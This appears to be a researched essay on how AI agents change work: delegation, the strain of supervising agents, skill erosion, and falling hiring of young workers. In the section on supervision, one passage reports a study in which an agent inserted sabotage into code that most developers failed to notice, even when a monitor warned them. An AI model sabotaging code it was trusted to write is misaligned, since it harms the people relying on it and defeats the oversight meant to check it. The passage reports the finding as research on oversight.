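Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from the 28% they recalled for a year earlier. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. That was the lowest of five bands in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, so it groups people who delegated nothing with people who delegated a fifth. Respondents may also have differed on whether "fully delegate" allowed for a light check.

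Staff delegated work that was easy to check, unimportant or boring, and kept high-level design and anything that depended on taste. Some were less likely to give Claude a task the more it excited them. They said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves, and that 27% of it wouldn't have been done without Claude. In most kinds of work, they reported spending slightly less time and producing a good deal more. A minority spent much longer, often because they had to clean up or understand code they hadn't written.

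These engineers could largely choose which work to hand over, and they chose what suited them. Even so, some missed writing code, and one senior engineer regretted that junior colleagues now took their questions to Claude.

State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) summarises a June 2026 report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Its success rate on the company's hardest engineering tasks, which have no clear specification, rose from about 26% to 76% in six months. In April, one engineer supervised Claude while it made more than 800 fixes that the engineer thought would have taken a person four years. People still direct and review the work, and Claude remains weak at choosing goals.

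By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers produce, but others at METR disagree.

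The 2026 figures don't include a new answer to the question about full delegation. The closest substitute is a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, part of a series that Anthropic (2026) launched in April. According to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, 33% said AI could handle 30–60% of their tasks, 14% said 60–90% and about 4% said all of them. The headline is too strong, because the 51% behind it include everyone who chose the 30–60% range. A task that AI "could handle" may still need a person to check it.

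### How much involvement workers want

Most employees have less say than Anthropic's engineers over which tasks they keep. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs that can be done on a computer. The workers rated how much they wanted AI to do each task and placed the task on the Human Agency Scale, which runs from no human involvement to constant involvement.

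| Level | Division of work | Possible example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The AI does the task alone | Matching payments to orders |
| H2 | The AI needs a little human input to do its best | Refunding a coat with a broken zip |
| H3 | Person and AI are equal partners and do better than either alone | Planning next winter's range |
| H4 | The AI needs human input to finish the task | Agreeing terms with a new supplier |
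| H5 | The AI can't work without continuous human involvement | Settling a dispute between two employees |

In 45.2% of occupations, workers most often chose H3, an equal partnership between worker and AI agent. Workers leaned towards automation for 46.1% of tasks, even after the researchers had prompted them to think about losing their jobs and how much they enjoyed the work. Their most common reason for wanting automation, given in 69% of favourable answers, was to free time for more valuable work.

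Shao and colleagues then had 52 AI experts rate what AI could do, and sorted the tasks into four zones. In the "green light" zone, workers want automation and AI can provide it. In the "red light" zone, AI can do tasks that workers would rather keep. The "R&D opportunity" zone contains tasks that workers want to hand over but AI can't yet do, and the "low priority" zone contains tasks that workers don't want automated and AI can't do. The researchers also matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks they target. Of these matches, 41% fell in the red-light and low-priority zones, where workers mostly don't want automation.

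The experts rated the tasks between January and May 2025, so the zones are out of date. Unless workers have changed their minds, better agents will have moved many tasks from "opportunity" to "green light" and many others from "low priority" to "red light," so there are now more tasks that AI can do but people want to keep.

Some may well have changed their minds. Of the workers who expressed worries about AI, 45% mentioned not trusting it to be accurate or reliable, and a better agent gives them less reason to worry. The wording of the scale adds to the doubt, because Shao and colleagues treat the answers as the involvement that workers desire, but the question asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A buyer may have chosen H3 for planning the winter range because they love planning it, or because they expected the AI to do it badly. They would still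 object to an agent that did it well only if they love the planning.

### Less work, but more tiring

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-summer 2026 survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 83% said that agents had reduced their workload and 72% that coding had become more enjoyable. But 63% rated at least five of ten supervisory activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both this and a lighter workload. The most common sources of fatigue were understanding code they hadn't written (59%), keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%) and not knowing whether the work was correct and complete (57%).

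The two answers are compatible, because a person can have less to do and still find each remaining hour harder, like the clerk who now sees only unusual claims. A survey at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, is consistent with this. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% of technical staff who used agents felt a lower mental load and 31% a higher one. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired". The median time saved was ten hours a week, but people who saved more hours were hardly more likely to report a lighter load.

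*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) tested developers on understanding existing code and found that AI assistance increased their workload, however experienced they were. They still had to understand the code, but they also had to manage the assistant and compare its account with their own. The increase was about the same for small and large programs, which suggests that it came from the assistant and not from the code. Agents save people the effort of writing, but they help much less in a job that consists mainly of understanding what an agent wrote.

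Accountability adds to the workload. In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), one practitioner described checking results line by line because "I'm accountable for it". A company that names an owner for each agent wants this kind of checking, but the owner needs time for it.

Several agents working at once produce far more than anyone can read. *ParallelPilot* (2026) cites measurements of coding agents writing 34 to 47 tokens per second, while an average adult reads about five. An hour of one agent's output would take six to nine hours to read, and an hour from three agents would take 19 to 27. Supervisors have to skip most of it. In another study that *ParallelPilot* cites, 94% of more than 100 developers failed to notice sabotage that an agent had inserted, and 56% accepted the malicious code even when a monitor had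 warned them.

People also don't always focus their attention where the risk is greatest. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most of their agents' code often approved at least one kind of action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without looking closely. Knowing about the danger evidently doesn't give people the time or energy to guard against it, since developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% versus 43%).

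The developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to say that agents had made their work less satisfying (a correlation of 0.34). Dissatisfaction could also be the cause, since people who dislike their work may find every part of it more tiring. The sample was also far from random. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, rushed answers and suspected bots.

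### Where the hours go

Developers generally say they write less and review more. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed the same 88 people twice. In the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code than they would without AI. Between the two, 40% raised their rating of the time they spent reviewing and 23% lowered it.

Such reports need caution, because people misjudge how AI affects their time. Wu and colleagues cite a randomised trial of early-2025 tools in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. Agents have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is a poor guide to their effect today, but the misjudgement is a reason to doubt that JetBrains staff save ten hours a week.

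Work records are more reliable than people's memories, but they seldom measure how long tasks take. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Developers at the company that He and colleagues studied merged about twice as many pull requests after the order to double output. Reviewing code is mentally demanding, so more requests put more load on reviewers, but the count doesn't measure how long each review took.

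Work with agents also leaves less of a record than older programming did. Agarwal and colleagues compared the logs of 404 JetBrains engineers with the code they saved. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Some of the extra tokens may have been wasted, but in 89% of the survey's evaluations of coding agents, technical staff had also used the agent for something other than writing code, such as analysing data, researching a topic or planning. Counting only commits and reviews misses the time people spend directing that work and reading the results.

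Some of the work also falls to colleagues. At JetBrains, 55% of survey respondents had handled material from colleagues that they suspected an AI had written, and they spent an average of 1.6 hours a week on it. The share was 73% among team leads and 50% among other staff. Some of the time one employee saves by using an agent is therefore lost by the colleague who reads the result, and the survey's question about hours saved didn't count that loss.

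We also can't tell from the surveys who benefits from the time that agents save. Anthropic couldn't tell whether its staff had spent it on more engineering, on reviewing Claude's output or away from work. If the shop's buyer saves ten hours a week and goes home earlier, the job has improved. But if the director has the buyer supervise two more agents in those hours, the buyer does more of the work that developers find most tiring, for the same pay.

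## Skill: what people must know to direct and check agents

A buyer who supervises two more agents places fewer orders by hand. If the buyer learned to spot bad orders by placing thousands of orders, the shop now depends on a skill that its staff no longer get enough practice to develop.

### Doing the work, recognising mistakes and directing agents

Working with agents takes three kinds of skill, and a person may be much better at one than another. At the clothes shop, doing the work means reading the sales figures and calculating how many coats to order. Recognising a mistake means seeing that an order for 400 extra coats can't be right. Directing an agent means telling it to leave returned coats out of the sales figures, and knowing how far to trust it with the rest.

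In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. The most common answer was doing familiar work faster (45%), followed by doing work that used to be beyond their reach (36.9%). Another 12.4% described new kinds of work, mainly directing agents and building things for them. To direct AI, developers had to write down standards and background knowledge they had never needed to put into words. Directing AI therefore depends partly on knowing the subject. This fits Anthropic's finding that expertise in the task mattered more than occupation to success with Claude Code.

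People seem to learn other parts of directing an agent, such as which features it has, fairly quickly. In *Agentic Education* (2026), 27 people rated their own abilities before and after Claude Code taught them to use it, and 26 rated themselves higher afterward. On a five-point scale, their confidence in making a change from start to finish without help rose from 3.4 to 4.3. These ratings measure confidence, not how well people direct an agent.

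Cheap agents make human work less valuable on tasks the agents can also do. Directing agents becomes more useful, but if most people can learn it quickly, it probably won't be well paid for long. Recognising mistakes becomes more valuable as agents produce more, provided the mistakes are serious enough to be worth catching. Much therefore depends on whether people can recognise mistakes in work they no longer do.

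An old experiment suggests that controlling a system helps people learn to monitor it. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, had 18 people either control a moving display or watch an automatic system control it. Those in control noticed changes in the system's behaviour faster and more accurately. Practice at controlling also made people better at monitoring later, but practice at monitoring didn't improve their control. However, a review from the non-profit research organisation MITRE includes earlier work in which people detected failures better under automatic control.

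Steering a display is also very different from judging a stock order. Many people can recognise bad results in things they can't make. A diner who can't cook can taste that soup is too salty, but a buyer checking an order for coats has to find the mistake before the coats arrive. Experience of doing the work probably matters most where a fault takes a long time to show.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

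In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how designers of industrial plants and aircraft automate whatever they can and leave operators with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Because machines do the routine work, operators are out of practice when they have to take over in the rare hard cases.

Operators lose several kinds of ability when automation takes over their work. Physical skill fades, so a once-experienced operator who takes over may overshoot the target and then overcorrect. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they develop it only by acting and seeing what happens. Operators who run a plant by hand also have a mental picture of its current state, and some used to arrive up to half an hour before their shift to build one. When an automatic system fails, something unusual is usually wrong, so operators with weakened skills must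 handle a task that requires more skill than normal.

Bainbridge also pointed out that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and then asks a person to check those decisions. The person can't follow the decisions as fast as the computer makes them, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Much of this applies to agents, though the people checking them have more time. A clerk can take a day over a strange refund claim, and a buyer can open the sales table before approving an order. The loss of knowledge applies more closely. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. Similarly, the shop's buyer ordered stock by hand for years, but the buyer's successor may never do so. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about agents,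 and add that experts also rely too much on AI just outside their own field, such as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators intervene so rarely. By that reasoning, a company that buys a more reliable agent may need to increase its training budget rather than cut it.

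### Missing juniors and experts who train their replacements

Catalini and colleagues turn this worry into economics. Their "Missing Junior Loop" treats experience as a stock that people build up through study and practice and gradually lose:

change in *S* = *δ* · *E*^*γ* · (*P* + *σQ*)^(1−*γ*) − *dS*.

*S* is experience. *E* is time spent on education, *P* on routine work and *Q* on simulated practice. *σ* is the realism of the simulation, from 0 to 1. A higher *γ* means theory matters more. *d* is the rate at which experience fades, and *δ* sets the overall speed of learning.

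This formula multiplies education and practice together, so somebody who never practises gains no experience however much they study. Suppose the two matter equally (*γ* = 0.5) and agents cut a junior buyer's practice from 40 hours a month to ten. The buyer's experience eventually settles at half of what it would have been. Education alone could make up the difference only if the buyer studied four times as much. Adding 60 hours a month of simulated practice would also make up the difference, if simulation is half as good as real work.

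The formula leaves out time spent checking agents. It therefore assumes that a junior who reviews 1,000 of an agent's orders, and later finds out which ones sold, would learn nothing. Kessel and Wickens's result gives this assumption some support, but the people monitoring in their study watched a screen and didn't investigate anything. The loop also depends on the earlier assumption that people do less routine work as agents do more.

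The "Codifier's Curse" concerns people who already have experience. When the buyer corrects an agent's order, the correction can become an instruction or training data, and the agent needs the buyer a little less next time. If *K* is the knowledge that machines can use, *J* the hours that experts spend on judgement and *R* the hours that people spend on routine work, then

change in *K* = *δK*(*J* + *R*) + *βJ*.

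The first term represents ordinary research, which builds on what is already known. The second represents knowledge that firms capture from experts while the experts work, and *β* measures how efficiently firms capture it. One expert can't prevent this capture by refusing to help, because another with similar knowledge will take the fee.

Choudhuri's developers are already writing down what they know for AI to use, but this doesn't show that doing so has made them less valuable. The curse applies only if experts can put their knowledge into a form machines can use, others share it, and new problems don't arise faster than agents learn to solve old ones. Fashion changes every winter, so a buyer may keep finding problems that last year's corrections don't cover.

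The two effects partly offset each other. If agents absorbed everything experts know, the shop would have less need for a new generation of buyers to check them. The lack of juniors matters most if agents learn enough to replace them but still make mistakes that only an experienced buyer would catch. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate how long this situation might last.

### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

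In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They gave 52 developers two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write the whole solution. After up to 35 minutes, everyone took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used.

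Developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who had not averaged 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. Those with AI were not faster by a statistically significant margin, but all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it did not. The biggest gap in scores was in debugging, the part of the quiz closest to checking an agent's work. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them how to debug.

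Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and grouped most of the AI users by habit.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
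| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The developers chose these habits themselves, and the groups are very small. Curious people may ask more questions and learn more, so the table doesn't establish that asking for explanations protects learning. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chatbot did, because people who use agents spend less time thinking about what to ask.

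In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to program a game similar to noughts and crosses. They randomly assigned some students to use an agent that edited their code directly. The rest used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, general examples, so these students had to write the program themselves.

Students who used the agent finished sooner than those who used the chatbot, and their programs met more of the requirements. But they then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, such as what would happen if a certain line changed. If scores follow a bell curve, the average agent user scored below about four in five chatbot users. Next, everyone had to add features to their program using only the chatbot for help. Agent users did little better, even though they started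 with better programs. Among students whose first programs were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

Among students who used the agent, those with a weak background in programming handed in work as accurate as that of stronger students, but they understood it less. A manager couldn't have told from the finished programs alone which students would notice a fault in them.

Careful review helped less than one might expect. Agent users who approved changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes automatically. But the careful reviewers knew more to begin with, and even they understood less on average than students who had written their own code. Most users, including one who said "I didn't have to think at all," still preferred the agent.

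The same pattern appears outside programming. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people, in which those given AI did better while they had it, but did worse and gave up more often once they lost it. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), they solved 57% of fraction problems without the assistant, compared with 73% for people who had never had one. The first group lost the assistant without warning, so surprise may explain part of the gap.

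*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse on later puzzles without it. Their worse performance could partly be because weaker players ask for more help. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial in which almost 1,000 BCG consultants did better at unfamiliar data science tasks with AI. Shen and Tamkin note that such gains disappeared when consultants lost access.

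These experiments are short, and most measure what people learned in one sitting, not what they forget over years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning only in small groups, and that AI companies' usage data cover huge numbers of people but don't measure learning. Nobody yet knows whether AI is eroding skills across the workforce.

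### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from Polish doctors who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics that introduced AI to point out these growths on screen. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

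Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations. Afterwards, that rate fell to 22.4%, a difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors still practised without AI during the later period, because the clinics switched it off on some days, and nearly half of the later examinations in the data were done without it.

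The study wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors who had used AI with doctors who hadn't, so something other than AI may have affected the results. In comments gathered by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. Doctors may miss more when they are busier. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in this study.

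A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and recorded how often each doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
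| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Their figure was higher after using AI than before, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, so there was no clear sign that they had gained or lost skill. Their figure is less certain than the experienced doctors' because some of them did very few examinations in the last phase.

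The two studies may not conflict as much as they seem. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so they may have missed mainly small or less dangerous growths, and the Norwegian study didn't count polyps under five millimetres. Workload may also explain the Polish result. The studies suggest that experienced doctors are unlikely to lose a lot of skill quickly, but they don't rule out a small loss or one that takes years.

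Losing a skill is easier to fix than never having learned it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, points out that a lost skill shows up when someone does worse on a test they used to pass, and that the obvious remedy is to resume practice. A trainee who has always used AI has no earlier score to compare with.

### Where AI might help people learn

AI doesn't always weaken skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

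Armstrong and Shah found that AI had no consistent effect on the skills that jobs require in the companies they studied. Some companies used AI to reduce the skill a task needed or to help newcomers learn faster. Other uses required at least as much subject knowledge as before. The companies also disagreed about what training people needed. Armstrong and Shah conclude that employers have a good deal of choice over how skill requirements change.

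In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the developers who asked the AI assistant about concepts scored 65%, about the same as the developers without AI, and could still ask it for help when they got stuck. Only the two people who questioned the assistant about finished code scored much higher than the group without AI. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that explanations can keep AI use from harming learning than that they speed learning up.

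### What Claude users say about their skills

People who use AI at work are mostly optimistic about their own skills. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 57% said AI had made their skills more valuable and 68% said they learn more with it. Users who more often handed whole tasks to AI were more likely to say their skills had gained value, but about as likely as others to say they were learning more.

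Respondents were less hopeful for junior colleagues. More than a third thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60% chance of losing their job within a year, while 10% thought they were likely or very likely to lose their own. People with at least 15 years' experience thought AI could do a smaller share of their work than people in their first year did, by about ten percentage points. When respondents explained what AI would never be able to do, they most often mentioned judgement and knowledge of the situation.

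The survey doesn't represent workers in general. It left out people who rarely use Claude, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees. People are also poor judges of what they have learned, and Anthropic says its data don't rule out a loss of skill.

A skill can become more valuable because fewer people have it. If few new buyers learn to spot a bad order, those who already can will be able to charge more. The 57% who say their skills have gained value may therefore be right even if the supply of those skills is shrinking.

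### Remedies

Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to let operators run the system by hand for a short period in each shift. At the shop, clerks could decide 200 of the month's 10,000 refund requests without seeing the agent's answer. At ten minutes each, this would take 33 hours a month. Choosing these requests at random would also help the shop track the agent's error rate, but clerks would learn more from unusual requests than from routine ones such as broken zips.

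Doctors at the Polish clinics worked without AI nearly half the time, so if AI did cause them to find fewer adenomas, that much unaided practice wasn't enough to prevent it. People also have to actually avoid AI during unaided practice. In one of Shen and Tamkin's early trial runs, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings.

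With simulated cases, people can practise handling rare problems and find out immediately whether they were right. The shop could show a trainee last year's sales figures, ask for an order, and then reveal what sold, which would otherwise take months to find out. Researchers tested simple simulations in the 1970s, and Bainbridge reports that pictures of a control panel were enough to teach some kinds of fault detection. But a simulation can't include a fault that nobody has thought of, and practice at recognising known faults doesn't prepare people for new ones. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to produce personalised simulations that work better than traditional training, but they don't test any.

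Employers also need a way to check what people have learned, since an agent can make a weak programmer's work look like a strong one's. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, and identified those who went on to two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results fit the idea that qualifying rounds admit people who add AI to their practice and exclude those who use it instead of practising. Yao inferred how people used AI from their practice records, so the evidence is indirect.

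Redesigning junior jobs is the least tested remedy. Armstrong and Shah recommend jobs that help people learn and move up, along with training in judgement and knowledge of the field, but they don't compare companies that do this with companies that don't. At the shop, a junior buyer could work out an order before seeing the agent's version, then discuss the differences with the senior buyer.

Such a job costs money before it produces anything. Suppose a junior needs 400 hours of practice at £20 an hour, a total of £8,000, to go from catching 40% of the agent's mistakes to catching 80%. If the agent gets 10% of orders wrong and each wrong order costs £1,000, the training saves £40 per order checked. At 80 orders a month, the shop recovers its money in two and a half months. If the agent gets only 2% wrong, that takes more than a year, and the junior may have left for a rival by then. Each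 shop would do better to hire buyers trained elsewhere, but if every shop tried to do that, nobody would train any.

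## Employment: what labour statistics show so far

If employers prefer to hire people someone else has trained, beginners should be finding it harder to get work. If the wider claim that human direction and oversight are becoming more valuable is also right, demand and pay for experienced staff should hold steady or rise, and employers should create posts for people who supervise agents.

If AI makes the judgement of experienced staff more valuable, they should do better in occupations where AI is useful than in occupations where it isn't. Weak demand for beginners would be weaker evidence by itself, because employers might be using AI in place of their least experienced staff without valuing judgement any more than before, or might have stopped recruiting for reasons unrelated to AI.

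### How economists measure exposure to AI

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the most detailed figures. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, and covers firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

Payroll records give people's job titles but not whether they use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore gave each occupation an exposure score, which estimates how much of its work a language model could speed up. The scores come from earlier research by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate the tasks that make up each occupation. A task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. It counts half if the model would need extra software to do that. Suppose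 an occupation has ten tasks, and a model could halve the time for four of them alone and for another four with extra software. Its score is

(4 + ½ · 4)/10 = 0.6.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then divided occupations into fifths, from least to most exposed.

Exposure scores don't measure adoption, so a buyer at a shop without any AI gets the same score as a buyer whose agent places 600 orders a month. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so its ratings are a poor guide to what today's agents can do. As a check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with Anthropic's records of the tasks people bring to Claude. Those records measure real use, but only of one company's models, and they match requests to occupations by the task rather than the user's job. If an accountant asks Claude for a Python script, that counts as programming.

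### The 19% gap among young workers

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Between then and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11%. In the other three fifths, employment of people the same age grew by about 10%. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would have reached 110% of its starting level instead of 89%, so it is now

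1 − 89/110 ≈ 19%

below where it would have been. The 19% is therefore not a share of jobs lost, and nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Employment of the whole age group fell by only 2%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the most exposed fifth with the least exposed fifth, at firms in the records since 2018. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the two, in percentage points.

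| Age | No adjustment | Adjusted for each occupation's share of graduates |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the figures for the youngest group differ from zero by more than chance would easily explain, and the adjusted one only just does.

This gap arose because employers recruited fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs after 2022, and this likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere. A modest cut in recruitment is enough to produce such a gap. For example, if a firm has 100 beginners and 30% leave or move up each year, it normally recruits 30 a year to replace them. If it recruits only 24 a year and dismisses nobody, it has 94 beginners after one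 year, 90 after two and 87 after three.

Figures from Canada and Ireland show the same mechanism. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI, while people lose or leave jobs at about the same rate in exposed and unexposed occupations. The Logic reports a gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers of 13.9 percentage points in 2025, up from 2.2 between 2015 and 2019. An Irish government report, quoted by Gizmodo, also found that the labour market had adjusted to AI mainly through hiring and entry. The Missing Junior Loop that Catalini and colleagues describe would begin this way, because people who never get a first job can't practise on the job.

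### France and Canada

Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 French firms surveyed by the Banque de France in early 2026 expected AI to reduce employment moderately over three years. Total employment is a poor measure of early effects, however, because young people in jobs exposed to AI are a small part of the workforce. They made up less than 6% of employees in the ADP sample in November 2022, so an 11% fall among them would lower total employment by about 0.6%. Total employment in the sample grew by 6%.

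Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* summarises an earlier analysis by the agency, which found that employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for people without a degree than for graduates, which does not fit the AI explanation well because graduates use the technology far more. In Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026), 37% of workers with a degree had used generative AI in the past year, compared with 7% of those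 with no more than a high school diploma.

Part of the disagreement is about who counts as young. The earlier Canadian analysis groups together everyone aged 15 to 29. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that the weakness in the youth labour market was concentrated among teenagers, more than 20% of whom were unemployed by mid-2026. Teenagers mostly work in places such as shops and restaurants, where language models can do little of the job. A slump in those jobs could easily hide a smaller one among junior programmers. Hiring can also fall in unexposed jobs and still fall more in exposed ones, as the Bank of Canada's figures suggest it has, at least for workers of all ages combined.

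Canadians may also have used AI less than Americans. The share of Canadian workers using generative AI rose from 17% in September 2024 to 30% in July 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite American surveys in which it approached 50%. The comparison is rough because surveys ask about AI use in different ways.

### 1.5 million missing office jobs

White-collar employment as a whole has also stopped growing in the United States. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. White-collar employment is about 31.9 million, which is 1.5 million, or 4.5%, below the roughly 33.4 million it would have reached on its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar jobs have fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has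 added 4.4 million.

The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring, not layoffs. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring surge may explain some of it. The end of the surge isn't a complete explanation, because if firms had only shed their excess hires, employment should have returned to its trend instead of falling well below it. But the trend is a guess about what would have happened, and office employment might have grown more slowly after 2019 even without AI.

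Output doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) notes that finance, information and business services have increased their output while employing fewer people. AI would have this effect, but so would firms cutting staff they never needed.

The same report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US includes a comparison that is more informative about beginners. In the year to June 2026, the share of job adverts aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. The shift is small. If 30% of an industry's adverts are normally for beginners, an 8% fall lowers the share to 27.6%.

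### Interest rates, remote work and education

US interest rates started to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so later changes in employment could be due to either. Iscenko and Millet (2026) think the AI explanation is flawed, and critics have proposed interest rates as one alternative. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested that alternative using estimates of how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates. When they accounted for this, the gap for the youngest workers barely moved, from 17.9 points to 17.8. Many of the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. However, the estimates are from before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may miss part of the effect of higher rates on office jobs.

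Earlier over-hiring is easier to rule out as the full explanation. Employment of young people in exposed occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, during the pandemic, then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, returning exposed occupations to their old relative position by November 2022. The remaining 17 points came afterwards, and the gap was still widening in 2026.

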